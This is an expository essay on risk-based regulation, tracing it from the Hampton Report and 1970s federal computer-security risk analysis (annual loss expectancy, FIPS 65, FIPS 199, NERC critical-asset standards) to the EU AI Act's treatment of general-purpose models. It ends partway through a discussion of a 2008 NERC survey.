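# Risk-based regulation of AI: its origins in computer security and whether it suits frontier models

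## What risk-based regulation means

Risk-based regulation imposes stricter duties, or puts more effort into enforcement, where the assessed risk is higher. For example, a regulator may ask more of a chemical plant than of a bakery, or inspect it more often, because an accident at the plant would probably hurt more people. Regulators in many countries have adopted the approach for food, pollution, workplace safety, banking and pensions. Legislators have since applied it to artificial intelligence, most fully in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 26*), the type and content of the rules should match the "intensity and scope" of the risks that AI systems can create.

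Much of the argument about this approach concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The large language model behind a chatbot, for example, may draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. Article 3(63) of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines such models by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The Act's list of definitions does not include that term. The closest term it defines is "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at least equal to those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and it uses "systemic risk" for large-scale dangers specific to such abilities. Both "frontier model" and "high-impact capabilities"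 are defined relative to other models, so an unchanged model can fall behind the frontier when a competitor releases a better one.

People who disagree about whether risk-based rules suit frontier models do not always mean the same rules. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, concludes that no single set of practices defines the approach and that the label is more useful for identifying some common features. All versions share at least the idea of risk.

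### Likelihood and severity

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act also defines risk as a "combination" of these two things, which it calls probability and severity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition.

The simplest way to combine the probability and severity of harm is to multiply them. According to Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), a study of AI laws and bills on both sides of the Atlantic, a mathematician would define risk this way. Suppose one machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a thousand people, and another kills exactly one person every year. Multiplication gives both the same risk, an average of one death a year, but plenty of people would still fear the first machine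 more. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act doesn't require them to treat the two machines alike, because its word "combination" covers multiplication but also a grid of "low", "medium" and "high", or an expert's overall judgement.

Risk also differs from harm as courts usually understand it, which is an injury that has already happened to a particular person. In Kaminski's account, risk concerns future injuries, usually counted across a whole population. It also implies choice, because people take risks to gain some benefit, whereas they avoid danger. A law about risk is therefore usually based on the assumption that people will keep using the technology, which is one of Kaminski's criticisms of such laws.

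Some dangers have no known probability. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that a technology trade association supported, Ebers (2024) follows the economist Frank Knight in using "risk" only for dangers with known statistics and "uncertainty" for the rest. Neither term covers harms that nobody has thought of yet. Deep uncertainty means that nobody can assign probabilities with any confidence, or list all the possible outcomes. The AI Act's definition of risk doesn't make these distinctions, and it calls for a probability without indicating how good the evidence for it must be.

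### Four arrangements with one name

Officials and scholars use "risk-based" for at least four regulatory arrangements, and soft cheese can illustrate the differences between them. Bacteria such as *Listeria* can multiply in soft cheese and make a small number of people seriously ill.

One arrangement is to sort products into tiers and attach different duties to each tier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this for food. Its staff scored pairs of foods and hazards on seven criteria, among them the frequency of outbreaks, the severity of the illness and the amount that people eat. They used the scores to draw up a list of foods for which businesses must keep extra records, so that investigators can trace a contaminated batch quickly. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the rule explain that the list takes in all cheeses other than hard ones, with exceptions for frozen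 cheese and a few other forms. A soft-cheese maker must therefore keep the records, and a maker of colby, which counts as hard, need not. Neither of them has to assess any risk, because the FDA did that for both when it drew up the list. (Congress has since told the agency not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028, as the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* page notes.)

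Regulators can also direct inspectors to the worst risks without changing the cheesemaker's duties. The same US statute requires the FDA to inspect high-risk domestic food facilities at least once every three years and the others at least once every five. The agency decides which facilities are high-risk based on the food, the firm's compliance history and the quality of its precautions. A hard-cheese maker with a bad record could therefore be inspected more often than a careful soft-cheese maker, even though only the soft cheese is on the record-keeping list. English councils do something similar at shorter intervals. Hart District Council's *Food safety for businesses* page gives a range from six months for high-risk premises to 36 months for the lowest category.

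A law can also require the firm to manage its own risks. Risk management is the cycle of assessing risks, deciding which to accept, reducing the others and checking the result. The cheesemaker would have to work out where bacteria could get in, choose controls (measures that make a harm less likely or less severe, such as pasteurising the milk), and check that they work. The dairy then does most of the thinking that the agency would otherwise do. Two dairies making the same cheese may take different precautions and both comply with the law. In the American system, this duty also affects inspections, since the FDA decides how often to visit a facility partly by how rigorous its "risk-based preventive controls" are.

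The last arrangement is a numerical limit on the risk itself. A hypothetical law could forbid the sale of any cheese that causes serious illness more than once in ten million servings. A dairy selling forty million servings a year would comply if its cheese made no more than about four people seriously ill each year. An authority would have to decide, and defend in public, that four such illnesses are tolerable, and someone else would have to estimate a rate too low to detect by testing a few thousand cheeses. A numerical limit is the most explicit form of risk acceptance criterion, which is the stated level or condition up to which a regulator or firm will tolerate a risk.

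Regulators adopt these arrangements with different aims. Ebers borrows a list from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in which a regulator may try to eliminate risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balance the reduction against its cost. The numerical limit for cheese is an example of reducing risk to an acceptable level, while Ebers classifies the AI Act as balancing risk against cost. The Act also combines two of the arrangements, since it sorts AI systems into tiers and requires providers of high-risk systems to run their own risk management process.

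Risk-based regulation departs from the uniform rule. An interview in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes* gives the example of a speed limit that stays the same regardless of road conditions. Such rules are clear and cost little to write or enforce, but they prohibit some conduct that is safe and allow some that is dangerous.

### The Hampton Report and the five tasks of a regulator

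The use of the phrase for inspections owes much to a British review. In 2004 the UK's finance minister asked Philip Hampton, "a leading businessman" (National Audit Office, *Regulatory quality*, 2008), to examine how regulators inspected firms and enforced the law. His report, *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005), covered 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than three million inspections a year.

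Many of those visits were to places that posed little risk. The Environment Agency had to visit every licensed waste site at least quarterly, and its staff inspected one pet cemetery eight times a year. Trading standards officers, who check things like shop scales and pub measures for local councils, made over 72,000 inspections of low-risk premises in 2002–03. In the same year they made 35,000 inspections of high-risk premises and left 40 per cent of high-risk premises uninspected. Only 36 of the 63 national regulators used any form of risk assessment, which means identifying possible harms and judging how likely and severe they are.

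Hampton recommended that all regulators base their enforcement on risk assessment and wrote, "No inspection should take place without a reason." The report estimated that its proposals could remove up to a third of inspections, or around a million. The Environment Agency had already cut its waste-site inspections from 125,000 a year to 84,000 after bringing in a risk assessment framework. The review covered only the administrative cost of enforcement, and Hampton expressly left aside whether the state should regulate a given activity or hold firms to a different standard. Risk-based regulation in this form mostly keeps the existing rules and changes how inspections are distributed.

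The government made the approach a statutory duty for UK regulators. By then agencies abroad were copying one another's systems, and Black and Baldwin (2010) described what the systems had in common in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*. They start from the fact that no regulator can enforce every rule against every firm all the time. Regulators have always chosen what to enforce, and a risk-based framework makes them choose openly.

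Black and Baldwin find five core elements in every such framework, which Fry restates as five tasks for the regulator:

- The regulator decides on its objectives, and so what the risks are risks *to*: public health, say, or the stability of banks.
- It settles its risk appetite, that is, which risks it will tolerate and at what level. In practice politics often decides this, because ministers and newspapers may tolerate less than the regulator does.
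- It assesses the possible harm and its likelihood, looking both at the dangers inherent in a firm's business and at how well the firm's managers control them.
- It gives firms or activities a score or rank. Some regulators use high, medium and low; the UK's Financial Services Authority had fifteen categories.
- It ties inspectors, supervision and often enforcement to the scores.

Black and Baldwin use the word "tasks" differently, to mean the day-to-day work of detecting bad conduct, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing the results and modifying the approach. They doubt that a risk score helps equally with all of that work, because it may show which firm to worry about without showing what to do about it. In their example, a company called Scatterco poses 90 units of risk and another, Millco, poses 80, so a regulator that goes after the highest score will start with Scatterco.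 But Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites, and spending £5,000 on enforcement there lowers its risk by only 20 units, to 70. Millco has one site and cooperative managers, and the same money spent there lowers its risk by 60 units, to 20.

The banking crisis of 2007–9 was a more damaging test. Hampton had endorsed the Financial Services Authority's risk framework as a model, but Black and Baldwin report a widespread perception after the crisis that risk-based regulation in the UK had failed to protect the public from the collapse of the banking system. One lesson they draw is that supervisors had scored firms one at a time and given too little attention to risks across the financial system. They also warn that the language of risk can hide uncertainty. A regulator can calculate probabilities from past incidents when these are frequent, but often cannot do so for rare events,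 and a number that looks certain may hide the doubts of the official who chose it.

### Four traditions, and where AI rules come from

Legislators have also borrowed from traditions other than the Hampton approach. Kaminski identifies at least four models of risk regulation and traces each to its origin.

Quantitative risk assessment developed in US administrative law between the 1960s and the 1980s. Agencies in this tradition define risk formally, measure a harm before they regulate it, and typically weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits. Risk regulation as democratic oversight comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before a project begins, mainly so that the public can read and debate the statement. Allocating enforcement by risk is the British model, which Kaminski traces to the Hampton Report. Enterprise risk management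 comes from inside companies, which continually assess and reduce their own risks, partly to avoid liability. Regulators can encourage it with guidance, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does with its frameworks for cybersecurity and AI.

These models do not correspond exactly to the four ways of regulating cheese. Democratic oversight, which would require the dairy to publish an assessment and hear the neighbours' views before opening a new plant, has no counterpart among them. The models can also conflict with one another. Enterprise risk management depends on employees being frank about what could go wrong, and they may be less frank if they know outsiders will read the file. Kaminski thinks this conflict explains many disputes over AI impact assessments, the documents in which a developer or user of an AI system describes the system's likely effects. Legislators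 may intend an internal management tool, while campaigners expect a public document.

Computer security is therefore one of several sources of AI regulation. Kaminski sees its influence most clearly in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which builds on the agency's cybersecurity framework, which in turn derives from enterprise risk management. The draft AI Act drew on product regulation and the British model. The EU's general data protection law built on earlier data protection law, and a bill in Washington State drew on environmental impact statements. The proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act mixed environmental and data protection models, with some enterprise risk management throughout.

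Kaminski calls the draft AI Act a clear descendant of the British model. That seems right about the sorting of activities by risk, though Hampton's scores were mainly meant to allocate inspectors, whereas the AI Act's tiers change what the law requires of a company. The influence of product law is easier to see. A commentary on the final text, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as product safety legislation "at heart". The definition of risk in Article 3(2) is also nearly word for word the one in the EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry reproduces. The European Union (2024) used the same two parts, likelihood and magnitude, to define "cybersecurity risk" in its Cyber Resilience Act. Because this definition is common, it is poor evidence that an AI rule came out of computer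 security. The NIST framework's origin in computer security is better documented. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* points out that the American guidance is also voluntary, whereas the European duties are binding.

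## How computer security first put a number on risk

In the 1970s, staff at the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, worked out how a government computer centre could put a dollar figure on its security risks. They used the annual loss expectancy (ALE), which is the estimated cost of one event multiplied by the expected number of events a year. If a power failure costs a centre $10,000 and the centre expects two a year, the ALE for power failures is $20,000. A manager who trusts that estimate can justify spending $5,000 a year on a generator that prevents the failures, but not $50,000.

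### From six kinds of loss to a federal order

Defence researchers had wanted such a measure for some time. In 1967 a Pentagon advisory panel under Willis Ware of RAND, a research institute, noted that security risk was difficult to measure, which made policy harder to set. Boise State's *Module 1*, a textbook chapter on the history of these methods, also describes how two other RAND researchers, Rein Turn and Norman Shapiro, wrote mathematical expressions for the risk but had too little data to make much use of them.

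Turn attended a workshop of specialists in Rancho Santa Fe, California, in December 1972, which the bureau ran with a professional society for computer scientists. Robert Courtney, an IBM engineer who also attended, had a simple scheme of six risks, in which data could be destroyed, disclosed or modified, either by accident or on purpose. Peter Browne of General Electric, who set the goals for the working group on measurement, proposed starting from this scheme. He hoped experience would produce actuarial tables for such risks, like those insurers use, and thought that weighing costs against benefits would then be "a simple step".

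The working group's own conclusions, in NIST's *Controlled Accessibility Workshop Report* (1974), were less hopeful. Browne, Turn and Jeffrey Buzen of Honeywell defined risk as the probability of a threat multiplied by the exposure, meaning the dollars that owners would lose if someone misused their data or programs. Their basic assumptions also included the statement "There cannot be a single-figure metric for security." Intruders who are blocked one way will try another, and some do not want money. Past attacks were so few that any statistics would rest on an extremely small sample, and a particular kind of attack might happen only once. Life insurers have neither problem, because people do not change how they die in response to mortality tables and there are plenty of deaths to count.

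Courtney still thought that managers needed a number, and explained why in *Security risk assessment in electronic data processing systems* (1977). An organisation should bring its risk within tolerable limits at the lowest cost, so it has to compare the cost of each security measure with its benefit. That benefit is a reduction in risk, which means nobody can value the measure without first putting a value on the risk. The argument explains why a rational buyer of security needs that value, but it doesn't establish that anyone can find it.

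Government agencies also had reason to want a method, because the Privacy Act of 1974 required them to protect the personal records they held. Susan Reed, who had co-edited the workshop report, adapted Courtney's work for them with Courtney's permission. *Automatic Data Processing Risk Assessment* (Reed, 1977) set out the scales and the formula that the bureau would later publish for the whole government. Reed called the report interim and asked readers to write in about difficulties using it.

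On 27 July 1978, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made risk analysis compulsory for federal agencies in *Security of Federal Automated Information Systems* (1978), better known as Circular A-71, Transmittal Memorandum No. 1. OMB was worried about computer crime and about badly designed systems that had made improper payments. Each agency now had to analyse the risks at every computer installation it ran. An analysis was required before the agency approved the design of a new installation, after any significant change to the building, hardware or software, and otherwise at least every five years. The analysis was meant to measure the installation's "relative vulnerabilities" so that the agency could put its security resources where they would prevent the most loss.

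Other duties in the memorandum also rose with the stakes, which makes it an early piece of risk-based regulation in the sense that legislators now use for AI. Agencies had to vet staff more or less thoroughly, from minimal checks to full background investigations, depending on how sensitive the data was and how much harm the person could do. (As OMB (1996) recounted, an appendix to another circular replaced the memorandum in 1985; the 1996 revision of that appendix ended compulsory formal analyses.)

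Agencies had to carry out a risk analysis, but OMB did not prescribe a method. It left standards and guidelines to the Department of Commerce, whose National Bureau of Standards published the *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), usually called FIPS 65 after its number in a series of federal computing standards. Agencies were free to use a method other than the one in FIPS 65. Soo Hoo notes in *How Much Is Enough?* that ALE never became an official standard, though many later designers of risk models treated it as one.

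### The procedure in FIPS 65

Senior managers begin by appointing a team from computer operations, systems programming, internal audit and physical security, along with those who own the data under review and those who maintain the programs that use it. The National Bureau of Standards advised against sending substitutes, and suggested meeting for only half of each day so that members could keep up with their ordinary jobs. Reed had reported an industry estimate that a team could consider at most about 2,000 data files a month, even in the best conditions. An agency could hire a contractor instead, but its own staff would still have to supply the information and make sure that they got a risk analysis rather than lists of weaknesses and "intuitively chosen solutions".

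The team first draws up three lists. One gives the cost of replacing the computers, data, buildings and other assets. Another gives the threats that the site realistically faces. A tornado, for example, belongs on the list in the interior plains but is only a remote possibility on most coasts. The last gives the safeguards already in place, including those that have another purpose, such as a log of who has borrowed which tape.

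The bureau admitted that nobody could think of every event that might harm a computer system. Its method therefore goes through the data files, or the applications that use them, because their number is finite. For each one, the team considers what would follow if somebody or something modified, destroyed or disclosed the data, or made the computer unavailable for a given time. The team assumes there are no safeguards, because it judges how well the existing ones work at a later stage.

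The team then estimates the cost and frequency of each possible harm. The cost is always in dollars, even if the harm is a career ruined by a leaked file or a pensioner's distress over a late cheque. Reed expected some readers to find this "a callous exercise in quantification", and replied that courts also compensate mental anguish with money. The estimates are deliberately rough. The team rounds each one to the nearest step on a scale where every step is about ten times the one before, and records the step's number, called *i* for impact and *f* for frequency.

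| Step | Impact of one event (*i*) | Frequency (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | once in 300 years |
| 2 | $100 | once in 30 years |
| 3 | $1,000 | once in 3 years |
| 4 | $10,000 | once in 100 days |
| 5 | $100,000 | once in 10 days |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | once a day |
| 7 | $10,000,000 | 10 times a day |
| 8 | $100,000,000 | 100 times a day |

The formula for ALE follows from the scales. An impact at step *i* costs 10^i dollars. Step 3 on the frequency scale means a third of an event per year, and each further step multiplies that by ten, so an event at step *f* happens 10^(f−3)/3 times a year. Multiplying the two gives:

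ALE = 10^i × 10^(f−3)/3 = 10^(f+i−3)/3

The formula divides by 3 because the scale treats 1,000 days as three years. A thousand days is about two years and nine months, so the formula turns "once a day" into 333 times a year instead of 365. That error of about 9 per cent hardly matters on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. The bureau thought that an estimate within a factor of ten was accurate enough for most of the analysis, and that a team could refine particular figures later if a decision depended on them. For teams that preferred not to calculate, it printed a table of answers, rounded further to $300, $3,000, $30,000 and so on.

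### A fraud that had never happened

A computer centre that had lost power several times in seven years could estimate the frequency of outages by counting them. For events with no history, the National Bureau of Standards recommended common sense, and illustrated this with a case of diverted cheques.

An agency's computer issues payments, with good automatic controls on the number of cheques and the total amount. But between a hundred and a thousand people may know that it is fairly easy to change a recipient's address without anyone noticing. One of them could send cheques to an address where an accomplice collects and cashes them. The team has no record of past frauds to count, so it has to estimate the frequency by reasoning. With so many people aware of the weakness, the fraud should happen much more often than once in 30 years, but probably much less often than once in ten days. That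 leaves two steps on the scale, once in three years (*f* = 3) and once in 100 days (*f* = 4).

The bureau told the team to choose between the two figures by asking how many people knew. If one or two hundred did, once in three years was more likely. If the number was closer to a thousand, or if managers tolerated employee dishonesty within limits, the team should choose once in 100 days.

The bureau did not say what a fraud of this kind would cost, but suppose it is $100,000, so that *i* = 5. If the fraud happens once in three years, the ALE is 10^(3+5−3)/3, or about $33,000. If it happens once in 100 days, the ALE is 10^(4+5−3)/3, or about $333,000. Suppose also that the agency could stop the fraud by paying clerks $100,000 a year to confirm every change of address. That expense would be three times the savings under the lower estimate, but less than a third of them under the higher one.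 The decision therefore depends on a guess about how many people know of a loophole, and a team that guesses 500 gets no clear guidance on which of the two frequencies to choose.

The example also contains an unstated assumption about honesty. A hundred people and one fraud in three years works out at one fraud a year for every 300 people who know the trick. For two hundred people the rate is one in 600, and for a thousand people at the higher frequency it is again roughly one in 300. The bureau offered no data for these rates, though they may be about right. In the same chapter it advised teams to leave the integrity of individual employees out of the analysis, because nobody can know what pressures a person is under. But the frequency of fraud by employees depends on how honest they are, so a team that estimates the frequency is also estimating their honesty as a group.

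The bureau wrote that risk analysis "relies heavily on the intuition, experience and technical knowledge of the team members". It considered the technique "still in the evolutionary phase" and had not made it a binding standard, because forcing every agency to use one method would have held back the search for better ones. Agencies were already legally required to produce a risk analysis, however.

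### Choosing safeguards

The team then adds up the ALEs for each threat and ranks the threats from most to least expensive. It draws a grid with the threats down one side and possible safeguards along the top. Each box shows how much the safeguard would reduce the ALE from that threat, what the safeguard costs per year, and the difference between the two. The grid also includes existing safeguards, but only at their running cost, because the agency has already paid to install them.

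Safeguards often overlap, so a team that judged each one separately would buy too many. In the bureau's made-up figures, measure A costs $10,000 a year and saves $24,000 beyond its cost, and measure B costs $17,000 and saves $25,000 beyond its cost. Together they save only $31,000, because they deal with some of the same threats. Adding A to B therefore saves another $6,000, which the bureau presented as a meagre return on the $10,000 spent on A. But the savings in its grid already exclude the cost of the measures, and on that reading A is still worth buying. The bureau also reminded teams to check that a measure against one threat would not make another more frequent. The workshop had made the same point about intruders who change their methods.

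Teams were to consider procedures and physical barriers, which gave the most security for the money, before buying special software or hardware. The guideline's main example, an imaginary agency in central Kansas, shows how cheap a remedy could be. The agency keeps its plans and budget files available on the computer all working day for top managers who seldom look at them. On the worksheet, this creates an exposure of several million dollars. In Reed's earlier version, the team asks around and finds that nobody needs the files immediately. The agency can load them on a schedule or at 20 or 30 minutes' notice, and the only expense is the time spent reviewing the requirements.

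### How agencies fared

In an early assessment of FIPS 65, Morse (1980), a contractor for the US Navy, compared it with four other approaches in *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Methodologies*. Morse praised it as a general statement of what a risk analysis is for, but mainly complained that it gave little help with making the estimates. It also required many estimates, because the team had to judge frequency and impact separately for every threat to every asset, in each of four kinds of harm. If 20 threats could each affect 100 files, the team would need 8,000 pairs of estimates. Morse doubted that two equally expert teams would reach similar results for the same computer centre.

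Morse worked for the System Development Corporation, which had written the method that came out best of the five, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. The criticisms of FIPS 65 are easier to accept, because the cheque example shows that two sensible teams could differ tenfold on a single entry. Morse wondered whether a risk analysis would pass its own cost-benefit test. Having a knowledgeable person spend about a week working through a published checklist of 954 security questions might do more good for the money, but it would not produce the dollar figure that managers needed to justify a budget.

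Another method, from the US Air Force, included a risk acceptance criterion. A centre whose ALE was less than 10 per cent of the value of all its assets did not have to consider new safeguards. Morse found no explanation for the 10 per cent limit. Because the next stage of the procedure was long and tedious, staff had a strong incentive to arrive at a total below the limit.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that civil departments' procedures for protecting personal and other sensitive data were generally inadequate. That finding, in *Automated Systems Security* (1979), drew on a survey made before OMB's order. When agencies sent in their plans for carrying out the order, reviewers found that they had understood its requirements in substantially different ways, according to GAO's *Central Agencies' Compliance With OMB Circular A-71, Transmittal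 Memorandum No. 1* (1980). In *Federal Information Systems Remain Highly Vulnerable*, GAO attributed some agencies' confusion about how much they had to do to deficiencies in the circular itself.

GAO surveyed 25 important computer systems at 17 civil agencies, including some that paid benefits to millions of people and some on which human safety depended. Franklin (1985) reported the results to Congress in *Automated Information Systems Security in Federal Civil Agencies*. Agencies had carried out a risk analysis within the past five years for 19 of the systems, but had used one to set the current level of security for only 14. They had applied the full risk management process, from judging how sensitive the data was to choosing the most suitable safeguards, to just eight. Officials at several agencies attributed the gaps in their security programmes to a lack of management commitment, money,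 and help in putting the policy into practice.

These numbers come from questionnaires and follow-up interviews. GAO did not test whether any of the safeguards worked, so there is no way to tell whether the 14 systems with security based on an analysis were safer than the others. The numbers do show that an agency could meet the five-year deadline and then not use the analysis.

In *Measuring Risk* (2015), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University studies the arguments over risk analysis in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Slayton, regulators valued measurement because they associated it with objectivity, control and efficiency, but practitioners disputed its value and questioned the final figure. Slayton concludes that the main benefit came from the work of accounting for risks, through which an organisation could learn about itself, and that the figure was not an accurate measure of risk.

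The bureau's documents give this some support. The team in the Kansas example solves its largest problem by discovering that managers don't need their files all day, and it would have asked the same question if its ALE had been wrong by a factor of ten. The National Bureau of Standards had listed greater awareness of security as a secondary benefit of an analysis, while Slayton would put it first. The number still had some use in deciding which problems to look at and in defending a budget, as Courtney had argued. OMB had asked only for a measure of relative vulnerability, and a ranking can stay correct despite large errors if they all run in the same direction or if the risks are far enough apart.

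A law can require a document more easily than it can require learning. Slayton found that organisations were strongly tempted to treat risk management as a formality and skip the harder work of learning. The five-year deadline could not prevent this, because an agency met it by completing an analysis. Software that automated the calculations increased the temptation. According to Boise State's paraphrase of Slayton, automated methods appealed to people who wanted to avoid finding out about their own vulnerabilities, and a quick estimate to the nearest power of ten was a workable alternative.

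## From measuring security risk to a legal duty to manage it

In April 1995 OMB proposed to stop requiring the formal risk analyses it had demanded from federal agencies since 1978. According to OMB's *Security of Federal Automated Information* (1995), agencies had spent substantial resources on complex analyses with "limited tangible benefit" to security. Under the proposal, they could instead assess risks in general terms, without dollar figures, by considering a system's value, the threats to it, its vulnerabilities and how well its safeguards worked.

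Computing had also changed. In the 1970s, agencies mostly ran custom-written programs on central machines, and a team could hope to go through the data files one by one, as FIPS 65 recommended. By the mid-1990s, agencies used off-the-shelf software on connected networks, and almost every federal employee had access to some system.

OMB received 32 comments. Several commenters objected that formal analyses helped agencies find threats and weaknesses, and that without them it would be hard to convince senior managers that security was necessary. Courtney had given much the same reason for putting a number on risk. Others warned that security measures would not work unless agencies based them on a risk analysis, while supporters of the change thought the analyses were not worth their cost. OMB went ahead in February 1996. In *Management of Federal Information Resources* (1996), it described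 its new emphasis as "the management of risk rather than its measurement". It conceded that agencies still had to assess the risk to each system, because the Computer Security Act of 1987 required protection in proportion to the risk and the possible harm, but they did not need a formal analysis every time.

Neither OMB nor the commenters it summarised gave any figures. GAO's finding that some agencies completed an analysis without using it gives OMB some support. But it is easier for an auditor to check that a formal analysis exists than to check whether a general judgement was sensible. OMB partly made up for this by requiring each system to have a named person in charge, a security plan, regular reviews and a manager's authorisation, all of which were simple to verify. By authorising the system, the manager accepted its residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are in place.

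### Where likelihood drops out, and where it returns

Congress strengthened these duties in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA). The head of each agency must provide protection that matches the risk and magnitude of the possible harm. The agency must assess its risks periodically, reduce them to an acceptable level at reasonable cost, and test its controls at least once a year. Congress did not define "acceptable", but it told NIST to write binding standards for sorting systems into categories and to set minimum requirements for each category. A 2014 law updated FISMA but kept this structure.

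NIST published the sorting standard, FIPS 199, in 2004. Under it, an agency rates the harm that would result if a system's information leaked (a loss of confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity) or if nobody could get at it (availability). These three cases are nearly the same as Courtney's disclosure, modification and destruction. Each rating is low, moderate or high, where low means a limited effect on the agency or on individuals and high means a severe or catastrophic one.

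One of NIST's examples is a control system that distributes electricity to a large military base. It holds live sensor readings and some routine office data. A leak would do little damage, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so the system starts with a low rating for confidentiality and high ratings for integrity and availability. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, a system's highest rating determines its overall category, so this one is high-impact. The agency then starts from a baseline, a ready-made list of controls for that category. Every baseline includes backups, and the moderate and high baselines also include a second site where the agency can run the system if the first one fails.

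The ratings describe the harm that would follow if security failed, and no step in the procedure estimates how often that would happen. A payroll system that is attacked every day therefore gets the same category as an identical system that has never been attacked. Under FIPS 65, a $10 million loss expected once in 300 years and a $100,000 loss expected once in three years both had an annual loss expectancy of about $33,000. Under FIPS 199, the larger loss would probably put the system in a higher category, however rare it was. NIST did choose the baseline controls with common attacks in mind, but an individual agency does not have to assess the threat itself to pick its list.

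Likelihood returns later. NIST's Risk Management Framework, which federal agencies follow to meet their duties under FISMA, has had seven steps since 2018:

| Step | What the agency does | Does likelihood count? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Assigns roles and assesses risks across the organisation | Yes |
| Categorise | Rates the potential harm under FIPS 199 | No |
| Select | Takes the baseline for the category, then adjusts it | Only in the adjustment |
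| Implement | Puts the controls in place | No |
| Assess | Tests whether the controls work | Indirectly, since weak controls make harm more likely |
| Authorise | Has a senior official accept or reject the residual risk | Yes |
| Monitor | Watches for new threats and changes to the system | Yes |

NIST's 2002 guide to risk assessment offered a sample scale for the steps that need a likelihood. A likely threat scored 1, a moderately likely one 0.5 and an unlikely one 0.1. The agency then multiplied that score by 100, 50 or 10 for a high, medium or low impact. An unlikely threat with a high impact scored 10, which the guide classed as low risk. An agency could use such a result to justify changing a particular control, but not to move the system out of the high-impact category, because the category sets the starting level of protection and is based on the possible harm.

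Private companies got a looser scheme. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, after a presidential order on the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water. The framework organises security work under headings (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, with "govern" added in 2024), and a company compares its current practices with its goals. It should consider the likelihood of a security incident, among other things. The framework has no compulsory categories or baselines, and NIST lets each company decide how much risk to accept. Using the framework is voluntary for companies, but a 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use it as well.

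European legislators put the duty on private organisations directly. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the cost, the state of the art, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights and freedoms. A company must therefore consider how much the people in its database could suffer, regardless of its own potential losses. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. Its Article 21 also requires measures in proportion to the likelihood and severity of incidents, but lists areas that every organisation must cover, including backups and supplier security.

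NIS2 mostly applies to medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors it names. This is a bright-line criterion, meaning a fixed test, such as a size or quantity, that determines whether a rule applies without anyone having to assess risk case by case. The directive then uses risk to decide how much those organisations must do.

### How American power companies chose what to protect

At first, American electricity regulators let each company use its own risk assessment to decide whether most of their cybersecurity rules applied to it.

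Since 2005 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has overseen the reliability of the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts reliability standards with the industry, and FERC can approve them, send them back or order changes. In January 2008 FERC approved NERC's first eight cybersecurity standards. The first, CIP-002, required each company to identify its "critical assets", meaning the power plants, substations, control centres and other facilities whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid. The company then listed the computers and networks essential to running them. The other seven standards, on matters such as staff training, physical security and recovery plans, protected what was on that list, so a company that had nothing on its list was exempt from them.

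A company chose its own "risk-based assessment methodology" to identify its critical assets. It had to consider certain kinds of facility, repeat the assessment every year and have a senior manager approve the result. A staff assessment by FERC (2006) had already described identifying critical assets as the decisive first step and warned that a company's size did not directly indicate how much its failure could harm the grid.

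When FERC consulted on the standards, one dispute was about likelihood. Applied Control Solutions, a consultancy, defined risk as frequency multiplied by consequence, but argued that there was too little data to estimate the frequency of attacks, so companies should assume one would happen. The power company Luminant also wanted the method to concentrate on consequences. FERC took a similar view, noting that the definition of a critical asset depended on how critical the asset was, not how likely it was to fail. As in FIPS 199, the method left out likelihood but was still called risk-based.

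Grid planners use a rule called "N minus 1", which requires the system to keep running after losing any single element. The rule works well for random breakdowns, because two large ones seldom happen together. But if a company applied it to cybersecurity, no single plant or substation would count as critical. One generating company pointed out that any generator in New England could conclude that its own plants were not critical, given the region's spare capacity. FERC called the result "nonsensical". A hacker can attack several facilities at once, or disable one for so long that others fail before it is repaired.

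The draft standards also let companies skip some security measures if they documented an "acceptance of risk". Entergy, a large utility, defended this as a long-established practice of senior managers. Another commenter warned that without the clause, companies would still make such decisions, but out of sight. FERC nevertheless ordered NERC to remove the clause. It reasoned that some risk was inevitable, but that one company's risk could spread to the whole grid, so the risk had to be acceptable for the system as a whole. Companies that needed an exception would have to give technical or operational reasons, report the exception and get approval.

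FERC nevertheless let companies choose their own method for identifying critical assets. Applied Control Solutions had warned that companies would report too few. FERC shared the concern but replied that there was no evidence this would happen.

### What the survey showed

The following year, Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about a survey covering July to December 2008. He reported in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009) that only 31 per cent of the separate companies that responded had identified at least one critical asset, and 23 per cent had identified a critical computer system. The share with a critical asset was 29 per cent among owners and operators of power plants and less than 63 per cent among owners of transmission lines.

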